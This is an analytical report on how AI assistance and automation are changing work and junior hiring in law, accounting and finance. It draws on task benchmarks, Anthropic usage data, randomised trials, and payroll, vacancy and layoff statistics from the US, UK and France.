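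In METR's data, success falls steeply as tasks lengthen. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a much smaller decline in other work. Fortune reported earlier figures on usable work from this MIT study. The researchers gave 41 language models text-based tasks drawn from O\*NET, and workers with relevant experience rated the answers from 1 to 9 as a manager might. Across 60,000 ratings, 60% of the answers scored 7 or more, meaning they were usable without edits, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The chance of a usable answer was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long.

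| Kind of work | Usable without edits | Effect of a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | No clear effect |
| Business and financial | 55.6% | About 4 points lower |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | About 3 points lower |

Legal work had the lowest success rate of all 22 groups, but only 600 of the ratings concern it. The figures also average over models released from 2023 to 2025, many of them weak by current standards.

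The study's design may explain part of the gentle slope. Each prompt contained all the information needed, but finding the facts takes much of the time in a long piece of legal work. The models also had to answer in 700 words or fewer. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out work with files and repeated conversations. But they argue that errors in the estimated task lengths can't explain the difference from METR's results, because the errors would have to be implausibly large, typically more than fivefold. They think the kind of task matters more, because METR uses software and research problems with fairly definite answers.

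Other tests disagree on whether AI does worse on longer tasks. Success on GDPval declined steadily as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index it stayed flat or rose slightly. Agents still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some projects that take people hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't use time horizons to summarise its results.

The slope matters because it affects how much warning workers get. Mertens and colleagues compare a steep slope to crashing waves, in which AI goes from nearly always failing at long tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time, so the workers who do them get little notice. They compare a gentle slope to a rising tide, in which AI improves at short and long tasks together. Workers then have more time to adapt, but can't escape by moving to longer or harder text-based work.

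Both studies use a curve in which the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fall by a fixed amount each time a task becomes ten times as long, 0.27 in the MIT data and 1.08 in METR's 2025 data. For a rough comparison, suppose that AI succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks on both curves, and that time horizons keep doubling every 2.7 months, as in the MIT data, or every 3.6 months, as in METR's.

| Length of task for a person | Gentle slope: now | After 1 year | After 3 years | Steep slope: now | After 1 year | After 3 years |
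|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 68% | 82% | 60% | 82% | 97% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 62% | 77% | 34% | 60% | 93% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 56% | 72% | 15% | 34% | 82% |

The time horizon grows faster under the gentle slope, even though success on any given task improves more slowly. When the line is nearly flat, a small upward shift moves the point where it crosses 50% to much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year in their data.

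With these figures, a task takes about two years to go from 50% success to 90% under the steep slope and about six under the gentle one. Assistance would last roughly that long, because AI would be good enough to help with the task but not to do it unchecked. Someone who expects assistance to be brief is in effect assuming that legal and accounting work will behave more like software work than like the tasks in the MIT study.

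If the recent pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to produce usable work 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. Failure rates of 3% to 12% would still be well above the 1.3% below which reviewing a simple tax return cost more than it saved in the earlier example.

Even gradual improvement in AI could change employment suddenly if firms with similar costs reach the autonomy threshold for the same work at about the same time.

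## How professionals use AI now and what they gain from it

Tests like GDPval measure what AI can do with a whole piece of work, while records of everyday use show how often people give it one. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed records in its Economic Index, a series of reports that began in early 2025. The reports classify samples of conversations with Claude by task and by how the person and the model divide the work.

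### Five patterns of use

A Claude model assigns each conversation to one of five patterns. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) counts two of them as automation and three as augmentation. The accounting examples in the table are illustrations.

| Pattern | What the person does | Anthropic's group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Automation | Has Claude turn receipts into an expense report |
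| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation | Asks for a client email, then for a shorter version |
| Task iteration | Works on the task with Claude over several rounds | Augmentation | Builds a cash forecast with Claude, changing the assumptions as they go |
| Validation | Asks for comments on their own work | Augmentation | Has Claude look over a finished reconciliation |
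| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation | Asks how a new tax rule works |

The classifier labels each conversation without any data on what the person does with the result. If a lawyer asks for a contract clause in one prompt and then spends an hour rewriting it, the conversation counts as automation. Feedback loops also count as automation, although a person is judging the drafts. Anthropic's automated share therefore overstates how much work people leave entirely to AI.

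### What the counts show

In August 2025 the automated share was 49% in Claude's chat product and 77% in API traffic, which comes mostly from companies' software. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) puts the shares for the same month at about 40% and 70%. It counts conversations that fit none of the five patterns as augmentation, which lowers the automated share and probably explains much of the difference.

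The automated share of chat use rose during 2025 and then slipped back. The last two automated shares in the table are upper limits, because the trade news site PPC Land gives only the augmented shares for those dates, 52% and 53%.

| Date of the data | Automated share of chat use | API use |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 43% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 77% automated |
| November 2025 | At most 48% | Still mostly automated |
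| February 2026 | At most 47% | Automation fell sharply |

The fall in the API may not mean that companies delegate less. Anthropic (2026) explained in March that Claude Code, its programming agent, now accounts for much of the API traffic and splits each job into many small requests, which the classifier labels separately.

Another analysis of the Index, *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026), puts automation at a much lower 21.3% of use. It counts only directive use as automation and classes feedback loops, which make up 32.5% of its total, as augmentation. Under Anthropic's definition, which counts both as automation, the share would be 53.8%.

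Jadhav and Danve also report a share of feedback loops three times as large as Anthropic's. In August 2025, feedback loops made up about 10% of chat conversations (the 49% that Anthropic counted as automated minus the 39% that were directive). Jadhav and Danve analyse patterns for 3,364 tasks, so they may have given a rarely used task the same weight as a common one. Either way, their 21% doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that about half of chat use is automated.

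### Whether delegation is replacing assistance

Between the first report and August 2025, the directive share of chat conversations rose from 27% to 39%. Appel and colleagues suggest that better models may need fewer corrections, that users may have learned to trust Claude with whole tasks, or that different people may have started using it. The shift appeared in many kinds of work, so a change in the mix of tasks doesn't explain it. Part of the rise in automation came from a new classifier, though. With the previous one, the automation share in August would have been 45% instead of 49%.

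In its latest release, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of output. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. A gap remained when the products ran on the same class of model.

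This is the best evidence in the Index that assistance can give way to delegation without a better model. But people who already want to hand over the whole job may choose Claude Code for that reason, and nobody knows how carefully they read the result.

The chat figures can also be misleading when tasks move between products. Suppose people bring 1,000 tasks to the chat product and delegate 60% of the 400 programming tasks and 40% of the other 600, or 48% overall. If half of the programming tasks then move to an agent, where people delegate 90% of them, the delegated share in the chat product falls to 45%, even though the share across both products rises to 54%. Anthropic reports that programming did move from chat to the API. The small decline in automated chat use since August 2025 is therefore weak evidence that assistance is not losing share to automation.

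Other findings favour assistance. People who signed up at least six months earlier delegate less and go back and forth with Claude more than newer users. More of their conversations also succeed, even on the same kind of task. People also stay more involved in better-paid work. In chat and Cowork, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations have 1.53 times as many turns as those about tasks from the lowest-paid third, and Claude writes 1.34 times as much per turn.

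None of these figures is specific to lawyers or accountants. Business and financial tasks made up about 3% of chat use in August 2025, compared with about 36% for computing and mathematics. The share of API use that went to automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026, but this category includes proposing investments and informing traders, which leave the decision to a person.

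I don't think the split between automation and augmentation can show whether assistance is ending. That would require tracking one task, such as contract review, across every product and recording whether anyone checked the result.

### Trials with law students

Randomised trials measure the value of assistance more directly, because they compare similar people working with and without AI. In the first such trial in law, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) gave some students GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used it.

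In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and other colleagues tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent, a legal tool that looks up real sources. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), a University of Michigan law school magazine, 127 students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent.

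*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower job, checking the filings in debt lawsuits when the person sued doesn't respond. Before the court can rule for the creditor by default, someone must check that the filings meet the legal requirements. In the study, law students made these checks with or without an AI assistant that cited the passage behind each recommendation.

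| Trial | Law students | Speed or productivity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 59 | Large, consistent gains in speed | Slight, uneven gains |
| *AI-Powered Lawyering* | 127 | Productivity up on five of six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent | Significantly better with both tools |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 | 25.9% faster on the average requirement | 6.0% more accurate |

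Newer tools improved the quality of the work as well as its speed. In the 2025 trial, o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but introduced some made-up material. The work of students using Vincent contained about as much made-up material as the work of students without AI.

Many of these gains are too small to meet the test behind exposure scores, which requires AI to halve the time a task takes, a 100% gain in productivity. The debt-case assistant would not count under this test, although it cut errors by up to 62% on the requirements that took the most searching.

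The debt cases also show how more careful work can take up the time AI saves. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. In 4% they found defects that should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10% they found inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each of up to 30,000 cases a year, or up to 2,000 hours. The study's trained research assistants needed 14.1 minutes per case, a pace that would take the court up to 7,050 hours a year. Even a 25.9% saving would leave about 5,200 hours, more than two and a half times the current total, so a court that wanted careful reviews could use the assistant and still need more attorneys.

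The form of AI assistance also matters. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time and didn't improve the work. One plausible reason is that readers must check a summary against the source before relying on it, whereas a highlight takes them straight to the source.

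A newer trial tested whether using AI makes students learn less, a concern if AI takes over the tasks on which juniors train. Schwarcz and colleagues gave AI to some of about 100 upper-level law students. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and students who had used it early on later understood the legal principles just as well as those who hadn't. This is encouraging, but the experiment was too short to show how delegating first drafts for five years would affect a lawyer.

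All these trials gave students set tasks, with no client to question and no court to punish mistakes. They mainly compared people using AI with people working without it. The trials show that assistance is useful, but the case for automation depends on how AI performs alone.

### Accountants and the value of experience

Jungho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants for *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025). They also analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms, working with a company that sells AI accounting software.

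Accountants who used AI worked with 55% more clients in a given week and moved about 8.5% of their time, up to 3.5 hours a week, from routine work to higher-level tasks. Their ledgers were about 12% more detailed, though not necessarily more accurate. They closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, 14.1 days after the end of the month instead of 21.6, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025).

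The 55% refers to how many clients an accountant works on in a week. The total number of clients per accountant didn't differ significantly, as the finance newsletter CFO Brew (2025) points out. Suppose an accountant has 20 clients and works on 10 of them in a typical week. With AI that rises to 15.5, so each client gets attention about every nine days instead of every fourteen. Clients get faster service, but the accountant isn't yet doing the work of one and a half accountants.

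Most of these figures compare users with non-users, so the differences may arise because better-organised accountants adopted AI sooner. Choi and Xie also ran a small randomised pilot, but the firm-level results don't depend on it.

Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that junior accounting staff gained less from the software than senior accountants because they more often accepted its output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. Senior accountants stepped in when the software signalled low confidence. In the GPT-4 trial, by contrast, the weakest students' work improved most.

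The two results are consistent if AI helps weaker workers most when they produce work and stronger workers most when they supervise it. A weak student with GPT-4 starts from a better draft than they could have written. An accountant who reviews automated entries has to know which ones to reject, and beginners often can't tell. As firms check fewer steps, more of the remaining work is supervision, so the gains from AI should shift towards experienced staff.

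### Where the saved time goes

Most workers gain little free time from AI. The accountants moved the time they saved to other tasks, and Danish researchers found that chatbot users in Denmark also spent most of theirs on other work.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms and hedge funds. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the results aren't representative, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), the company produced more in 55% of the uses of AI that had a clear benefit and cut costs in 19%. Employees benefited directly in only 7% and got more rest in 1%.

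Some workers hide how much time AI saves them. One executive found that staff wouldn't admit to saving ten hours a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. If this is common, employers underestimate how much of the work AI can already do, and they could change staffing abruptly once they find out.

Some of the time AI saves one person also creates work for others. Interviewees described colleagues who sent out pages of AI-written text that took seconds to generate and much longer to understand. At one company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. Fixing an error like that can use up all the time saved, and the work sometimes falls to someone else.

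### Who uses AI at work in Europe

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed a 2024 face-to-face survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Overall, 12% used generative AI in their jobs, but the share ranged from under 3% in some countries to about a quarter in others. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. Henseke cites estimates that three in ten European workers may have used AI tools by 2025, and that use among American workers rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026.

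An occupation's exposure to AI strongly predicted whether workers used it, but the link was stronger for some workers than others. At a given level of exposure, people were more likely to use AI if they had a university-level education, did more abstract work or had a say in how their workplace was run. Workplace size and how routine the job was made no clear difference to the link. Women used AI less than men, and the gap was mostly in the most exposed occupations.

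This pattern suggests that in 2024 adoption depended partly on whether workers could choose their own tools. If so, a solicitor or an analyst would be more likely to adopt AI than a bookkeeping clerk with fixed procedures, even if the clerk's tasks are more exposed to it. Assistance can spread one worker at a time, but automation usually needs an employer to connect systems and redesign the work. A survey of individual use would miss that automation, because no worker "uses" software that matches invoices on its own.

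Henseke also compared similar occupations in countries with different rates of AI adoption and found no detectable effect on whether workers reported losing or gaining tasks. So few people used AI at the time that the comparison could easily have missed a small change.

### Firms that leave work to AI

Few public accounts describe a law firm, bank or accounting firm that stopped checking AI's work on a particular client task. This may happen more often than is reported, since few firms would want to tell clients or insurers that nobody reads the work, and Anthropic's interviews were anonymous. But the available examples mostly show firms keeping people involved.

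One law firm in the interviews uses AI to draft some of its legal documents. Junior and senior lawyers then review the drafts together so that the juniors can develop their judgement. Adding a second person to the review is expensive, and it makes sense only if the firm expects to need experienced lawyers later.

Other companies reassigned people as AI took over parts of their work. The aim, in Anthropic's words, was to move jobs "toward the tasks that AI can’t yet accomplish" (quoted in Cawley, 2026, *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*). According to Huxiu, only two of the 58 companies had eliminated whole positions through automation, although nine had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer support and legal services. Unattended AI may be most likely to appear first in outsourced work, because a firm that has specified a task for an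 outside supplier has already done much of the work of specifying it for AI.

JPMorgan Chase has been unusually direct for a bank about AI's effect on its staff. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in February 2026 that the bank had "displaced people from AI" and offered them other jobs, according to Jadhav and Danve. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't say which tasks AI took over or whether people still check the work.

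The most detailed evidence on a company that delegates heavily to AI comes from Anthropic, though it is hardly a typical user because it makes the model. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company now processes more contracts, closes more sales per salesperson and writes more code per person.

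Human attention now limits how much work AI agents can do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and now check the process instead of every result. Work can therefore move from assistance to automation without a firm deciding to stop checking it, because agents produce more than anyone has time to read.

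## Hiring and employment in exposed professions

If firms are starting to leave whole pieces of work to AI, their hiring should eventually change. People who expect assistance to be temporary predict job losses that start with juniors, who do much of the research, document review and data entry, and then spread upwards as AI improves. People who think the tasks in a job are hard to separate, or that errors are too serious to go unchecked, predict that employment will stay roughly stable while the work changes.

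A fall in junior hiring can't settle whether AI assistance will give way to full automation, because both sides have reasons to expect it. A rule that requires a partner's signature can keep the partner in work without protecting the associate who used to write the draft. In a strong bundle, where a job's tasks are hard to separate, a senior may take back tasks that a junior once did. The two sides disagree about whether the losses will stop with juniors or spread to people with ten years' experience.

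### Young workers on American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups using GPT-4's 2023 exposure ratings and compared how employment in each group changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

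The study found no widespread displacement. Employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three. This leaves a gap of about 19% between the exposed jobs and the rest, up from 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than losses in the exposed ones.

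Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The gap among young people arose because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. Young people have left or lost exposed jobs less often since 2022. Base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses, which matter a great deal in banking.

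The losses were larger where people delegated more to AI. Each standard deviation increase in how automated an occupation's use of Claude was went with a fall of about 10% in employment of its youngest workers. Assisted use was not associated with such losses, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slight employment growth. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is replacing junior work, but it depends on Anthropic's labels for conversations, which don't record whether anyone checked the result.

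The findings apply to some of these professions better than others. Many paralegals, bookkeepers, trainee accountants and financial analysts start work between 22 and 25, but most American lawyers qualify later. Among jobs that people can do remotely, lawyers also have relatively low exposure on the measure used here, while bookkeeping clerks have relatively high exposure.

ADP's clients aren't typical of the whole economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In a large government survey it was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree more closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. These sectors include law, accounting and finance, but also software companies.

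Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. They checked rival explanations by adjusting for other features of each occupation. The table shows how far, in percentage points, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group had fallen behind that in the least exposed group by June 2026.

| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
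|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Of the three adjustments, only the one for education makes a large difference, and with all three the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If the market for all young graduates weakened for a reason other than AI, such as the pandemic's damage to their education, the lower figures are closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of that effect. Exposed jobs and graduate jobs overlap too much for the payroll data to show which explanation is right.

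### The decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly claims for unemployment insurance to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. The risk in exposed groups, including legal, financial and office work, began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It levelled off after the release, when an effect of AI should have grown.

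They also studied the LinkedIn profiles of 10.6 million people. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 entered the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this shortfall also began before ChatGPT was released. The same graduates were under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests that the whole market for new graduates had weakened.

Interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, are one possible cause. When borrowing costs more, companies attempt fewer takeovers, and banks and law firms need fewer analysts and junior lawyers to prepare them. These jobs are also highly exposed to AI, so comparing exposed and unexposed jobs can make an effect of interest rates look like an effect of AI. Frank and colleagues found that exposure seemed to have a large effect on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release, but the effect almost vanished when they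 accounted for interest rates.

Over-hiring during the pandemic recovery could mislead in a similar way. An accounting firm might need 100 juniors and hire 25 a year to replace those who leave or are promoted. If it hired too many in the boom of 2021 and ended up with 130, it could get back to 100 in two years by hiring only 10 a year. Its junior hiring would fall by 60% and its senior staff would be unaffected, even though AI had played no part.

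A correction to pandemic overhiring should end once staffing returns to normal, but the payroll data don't fit that pattern well. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points during the pandemic and was back at its earlier level by November 2022. It has since fallen about 17 points further, and kept falling after interest rates peaked.

Each study is weak where the other is strong. Unemployment claims capture people who lose jobs, but the payroll gap comes mainly from people whom firms never hired, and new graduates often can't claim. The claims data also end in October 2025 and the LinkedIn job records in December 2024, so neither covers the gap's latest growth. The payroll study adjusts for interest rates using rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, so it may miss what the 2022 increases did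 to banks and law firms. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who also raised the issue of interest rates, reject the AI explanation of the payroll results as flawed. That seems too strong now that the gap has kept growing, but AI could have caused much less than the full 19%.

### Firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, instead of comparing occupations before and after a product launch. They used the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI. Junior employment then fell sharply at adopting firms relative to the others, through slower hiring, while senior employment barely changed. This comparison is closer to what an employer decides, but a firm that recruits an AI integrator may already have been planning to cut costs. Frank and colleagues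 also point out that junior employment in these data began to lag behind senior employment in mid-2022.

AI can replace a lot of work inside firms without much change in total employment. Hampole and colleagues, whose data mostly predate language models, estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's average exposure to AI cut its share of the employer's staff by about 14%. When exposure was one standard deviation more uneven across the occupation's tasks, that share rose by about 8%, as workers moved their effort to the tasks AI couldn't do. Firms that used AI grew faster. Because successful firms may simply adopt more AI, the researchers used only the part of adoption that came from where a firm usually recruits. A firm is likely to gain AI specialists if the companies it hires from employ more of them.

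A growing company can employ more analysts even if AI replaces some of their work. If 200 of a company's 1,000 staff are analysts, and AI cuts their share to 19% while total staff grows by 10%, the company ends up with 209 analysts. Hampole and colleagues find that growth and replacement nearly cancelled out across the whole economy. Business, financial and engineering jobs did worst, but their share of employment fell by only 2% to 2.5% over five years.

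This offset may weaken as adoption spreads. An accounting firm that adopts AI early can win clients from rivals, but firms can't all do this at once. Once most firms use AI, growth has to come from clients buying more accounting, and the scope for that is limited.

### Fewer hires and fewer departures in France

The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports a similar pattern in France, where employment law is very different. Since late 2022, firms have cut permanent hiring of young people most in the occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. But firms that report intensive use of AI don't differ significantly from others in total employment.

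Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures from the underlying study by the bank and the business school HEC Paris. The researchers had a language model rate how far AI could do each occupation's tasks, then followed permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29 until March 2026. The most exposed occupations include staff who carry out economic, financial and commercial studies.

| Change since November 2022, ages 21 to 29 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
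|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

Employers in the exposed occupations hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year. Most of that fall may have little effect on the number employed, because fewer people are leaving as well. For example, employers who used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 90 would now hire 72 and lose about 69, so their young workforce would grow by about 3 a year instead of 10.

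When firms hire less, fewer people leave their jobs, which leaves firms with fewer posts to fill. AI could have started this cycle, but so could an ordinary economic slowdown. Either way, it hurts people looking for a first job, while those already in one are safer than one would guess from the hiring figures.

### Forecasts and graduate intake in the professions

The US government does not forecast steep job losses in the professions themselves. The table shows the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures and the change in jobs they imply.

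| Occupation | Jobs, 2024 | Forecast to 2034 | Implied change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | About 1.6 million | +5% | About +80,000 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,613,400 | −6% | About −97,000 |
| Paralegals | 376,200 | Little or no change | Close to zero |
| Financial and investment analysts | 368,500 | +5% to +6% | About +18,000 to +22,000 |
| Lawyers | – | +5.2% (older forecast, to 2033) | – |

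Even the forecast for bookkeeping clerks is a loss of about 0.6% of jobs a year, which firms could manage by not replacing some of the people who retire. But the agency's method largely assumes that rapid automation won't happen, so its forecasts are poor evidence on whether AI will remain an ordinary office technology.

Total employment can also stay stable while firms hire fewer entry-level workers. City AM's *ChatGPT wipes out entry level jobs* reports that Britain's four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG, were replacing graduate-level jobs with AI. It also cites data from the job site Adzuna, where adverts for entry-level work of all kinds fell by almost 32% in two and a half years.

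*Штучний інтелект перетворює кодерів, юристів та аналітиків на безробітних в Лондоні* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of a Bloomberg report, reports that banks are hiring smaller classes of junior analysts. Hedge funds that once hired three junior analysts to read company filings now need one person to supervise a model. This is the clearest example in these professions of AI assistance for one worker eliminating other workers' jobs. But it is an anecdote, and judging how common it is would require each firm's hiring figures over several years.

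Large law firms are even harder to assess. In London, they usually recruit trainees through their own schemes about two years in advance, so this year's intake reflects what partners expected of AI in 2024. If partners changed their minds today, the effect on trainee intakes would show up in about 2028.

AI isn't the only reason employers are recruiting fewer graduates. *Graduate jobs market slumps to new low* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that the British graduate job market has reached its worst point on record, and attributes this to both AI and the rising cost of employing people. *'AI is not killing all these jobs'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that hiring is falling faster in London than in any other large British city, but that LinkedIn's UK head doesn't consider AI the main cause.

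### What London's job adverts can't show

Bloomberg's *AI-Led Job Losses Bite for London’s Coders, Lawyers and Analysts* (2026) reports that a search for "finance analyst" on a recruitment site found about 80 vacancies in London in June 2026, down from more than 350 four years earlier. The Business Times' *AI turns coders, lawyers and analysts into ghosts of London's past* (2026) reports that adverts for corporate lawyers in the City, London's financial district, have also dropped from the hundreds to fewer than a hundred.

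Broader counts look much less dramatic. *Financial services hiring in London has never been so average* (Toulon, 2026) uses an official survey that asks British businesses how many posts they are trying to fill. *London Finance Jobs Market Hits the Brakes* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) reports a count by the recruitment firm Morgan McKinley.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
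| "Finance analyst" adverts in London, one site | Over 350 (2022) | About 80 (June 2026) | −77% or more |
| London finance vacancies, Morgan McKinley | 1,719 (July 2026) | 1,200 (September 2026) | −30% |
| UK financial services vacancies, official survey | 33,000 (average since 2001) | 30,000 (June to August 2026) | −9% |

The start date explains part of the difference. British vacancies peaked in 2022 and have since nearly halved, so any comparison with that year starts from a boom. The search term matters too, because a job now advertised as "commercial analyst" drops out of the count. The official survey covers the whole financial sector across the country, so a collapse in one kind of job might not show up in it. Morgan McKinley's count fell 30% in only two months, which shows how much these numbers can move for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do.

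Job adverts also reflect staff turnover more than the number of people employed. A bank with 1,000 analysts, of whom 15% leave each year, must fill 150 posts a year to keep that number constant. If only 10% leave, it fills 100, so its adverts fall by a third though it still employs 1,000 analysts. One advert can also cover fifty places on a graduate scheme. TheCityUK's *Another look at financial and related professional services labour demand* adds that firms sometimes advertise for reasons other than needing to fill the post.

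Online job adverts in Britain fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI. Schlicht (2026), in *Canaries in the column*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, sorted occupations into three groups by exposure. Adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed group, 10% in the middle group and 6% in the least exposed. Adverts for administrative jobs fell by 22%. In finance, 84% of staff work in highly exposed occupations, as do 63% in professional services.

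Schlicht still considers it premature to attribute the fall in junior hiring to AI. The occupations that score highly on exposure to AI are largely the ones that moved to remote work, and remote work makes juniors more expensive to train. Some firms may have stopped hiring juniors for that reason, even before AI became a factor. Minimum wages and employer taxes also rose in the same years.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

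Some banks now link job cuts directly to AI. Сизов reports that Standard Chartered intends to cut about 8,000 posts by using AI to work more efficiently, and that HSBC is considering about 20,000 cuts, mainly in support functions. Both figures are plans and reflect what managers expect AI to do. A bank that cuts jobs and then finds the software disappointing may have to rehire.

Companies also have reasons to blame AI for job cuts that have other causes. Investors tend to prefer an explanation involving new technology to one involving weak sales or a hiring mistake, and Frank and colleagues call such explanations "AI washing." To attribute a job cut to AI, an outsider would need to know which tasks it took over, whether the people who did them were the ones who left, and whether the company would have made the cut anyway. Announcements rarely include this information, and they count the jobs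 cut but not the people the company hires elsewhere.

Layoff announcements could also understate the effect. A law firm that recruits 20 trainees instead of 30 because AI now reviews its documents has no layoff to announce. If the main change is in hiring, as the American and French data suggest, layoffs will not show most of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite early, suggestive evidence from California that college-educated workers in exposed jobs are losing them at a higher rate. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that the net effect on jobs remains uncertain.

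### One reduction or the start of a decline

Even if AI caused much of the gap for young workers, the gap's steady growth from 15% to 19% would not by itself show that a transition is speeding up. A single, permanent reduction in hiring would produce much the same pattern for the first few years.

A hypothetical firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Each year it hires 25 22-year-olds, and 25 employees turn 26. In one scenario, the firm cuts its hiring to 20 a year when it adopts AI and keeps it there. In the other, AI keeps taking over more of the work, so the firm hires two fewer people each year, first 23, then 21, then 19, and so on.

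| Years after adoption | Young staff, one lasting cut | Young staff, intake falls every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 98 |
| 2 | 90 | 94 |
| 3 | 85 | 88 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 6 | 80 | 64 |

The number of young staff falls for four years in both cases, reaching the same level. With the lasting cut, it then levels off, because the firm has by then recruited all its young staff at the lower rate. The latest payroll data reach about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Firms adopted AI at different times, many of them well after 2022, so even a one-off change could keep widening the gap for some years.

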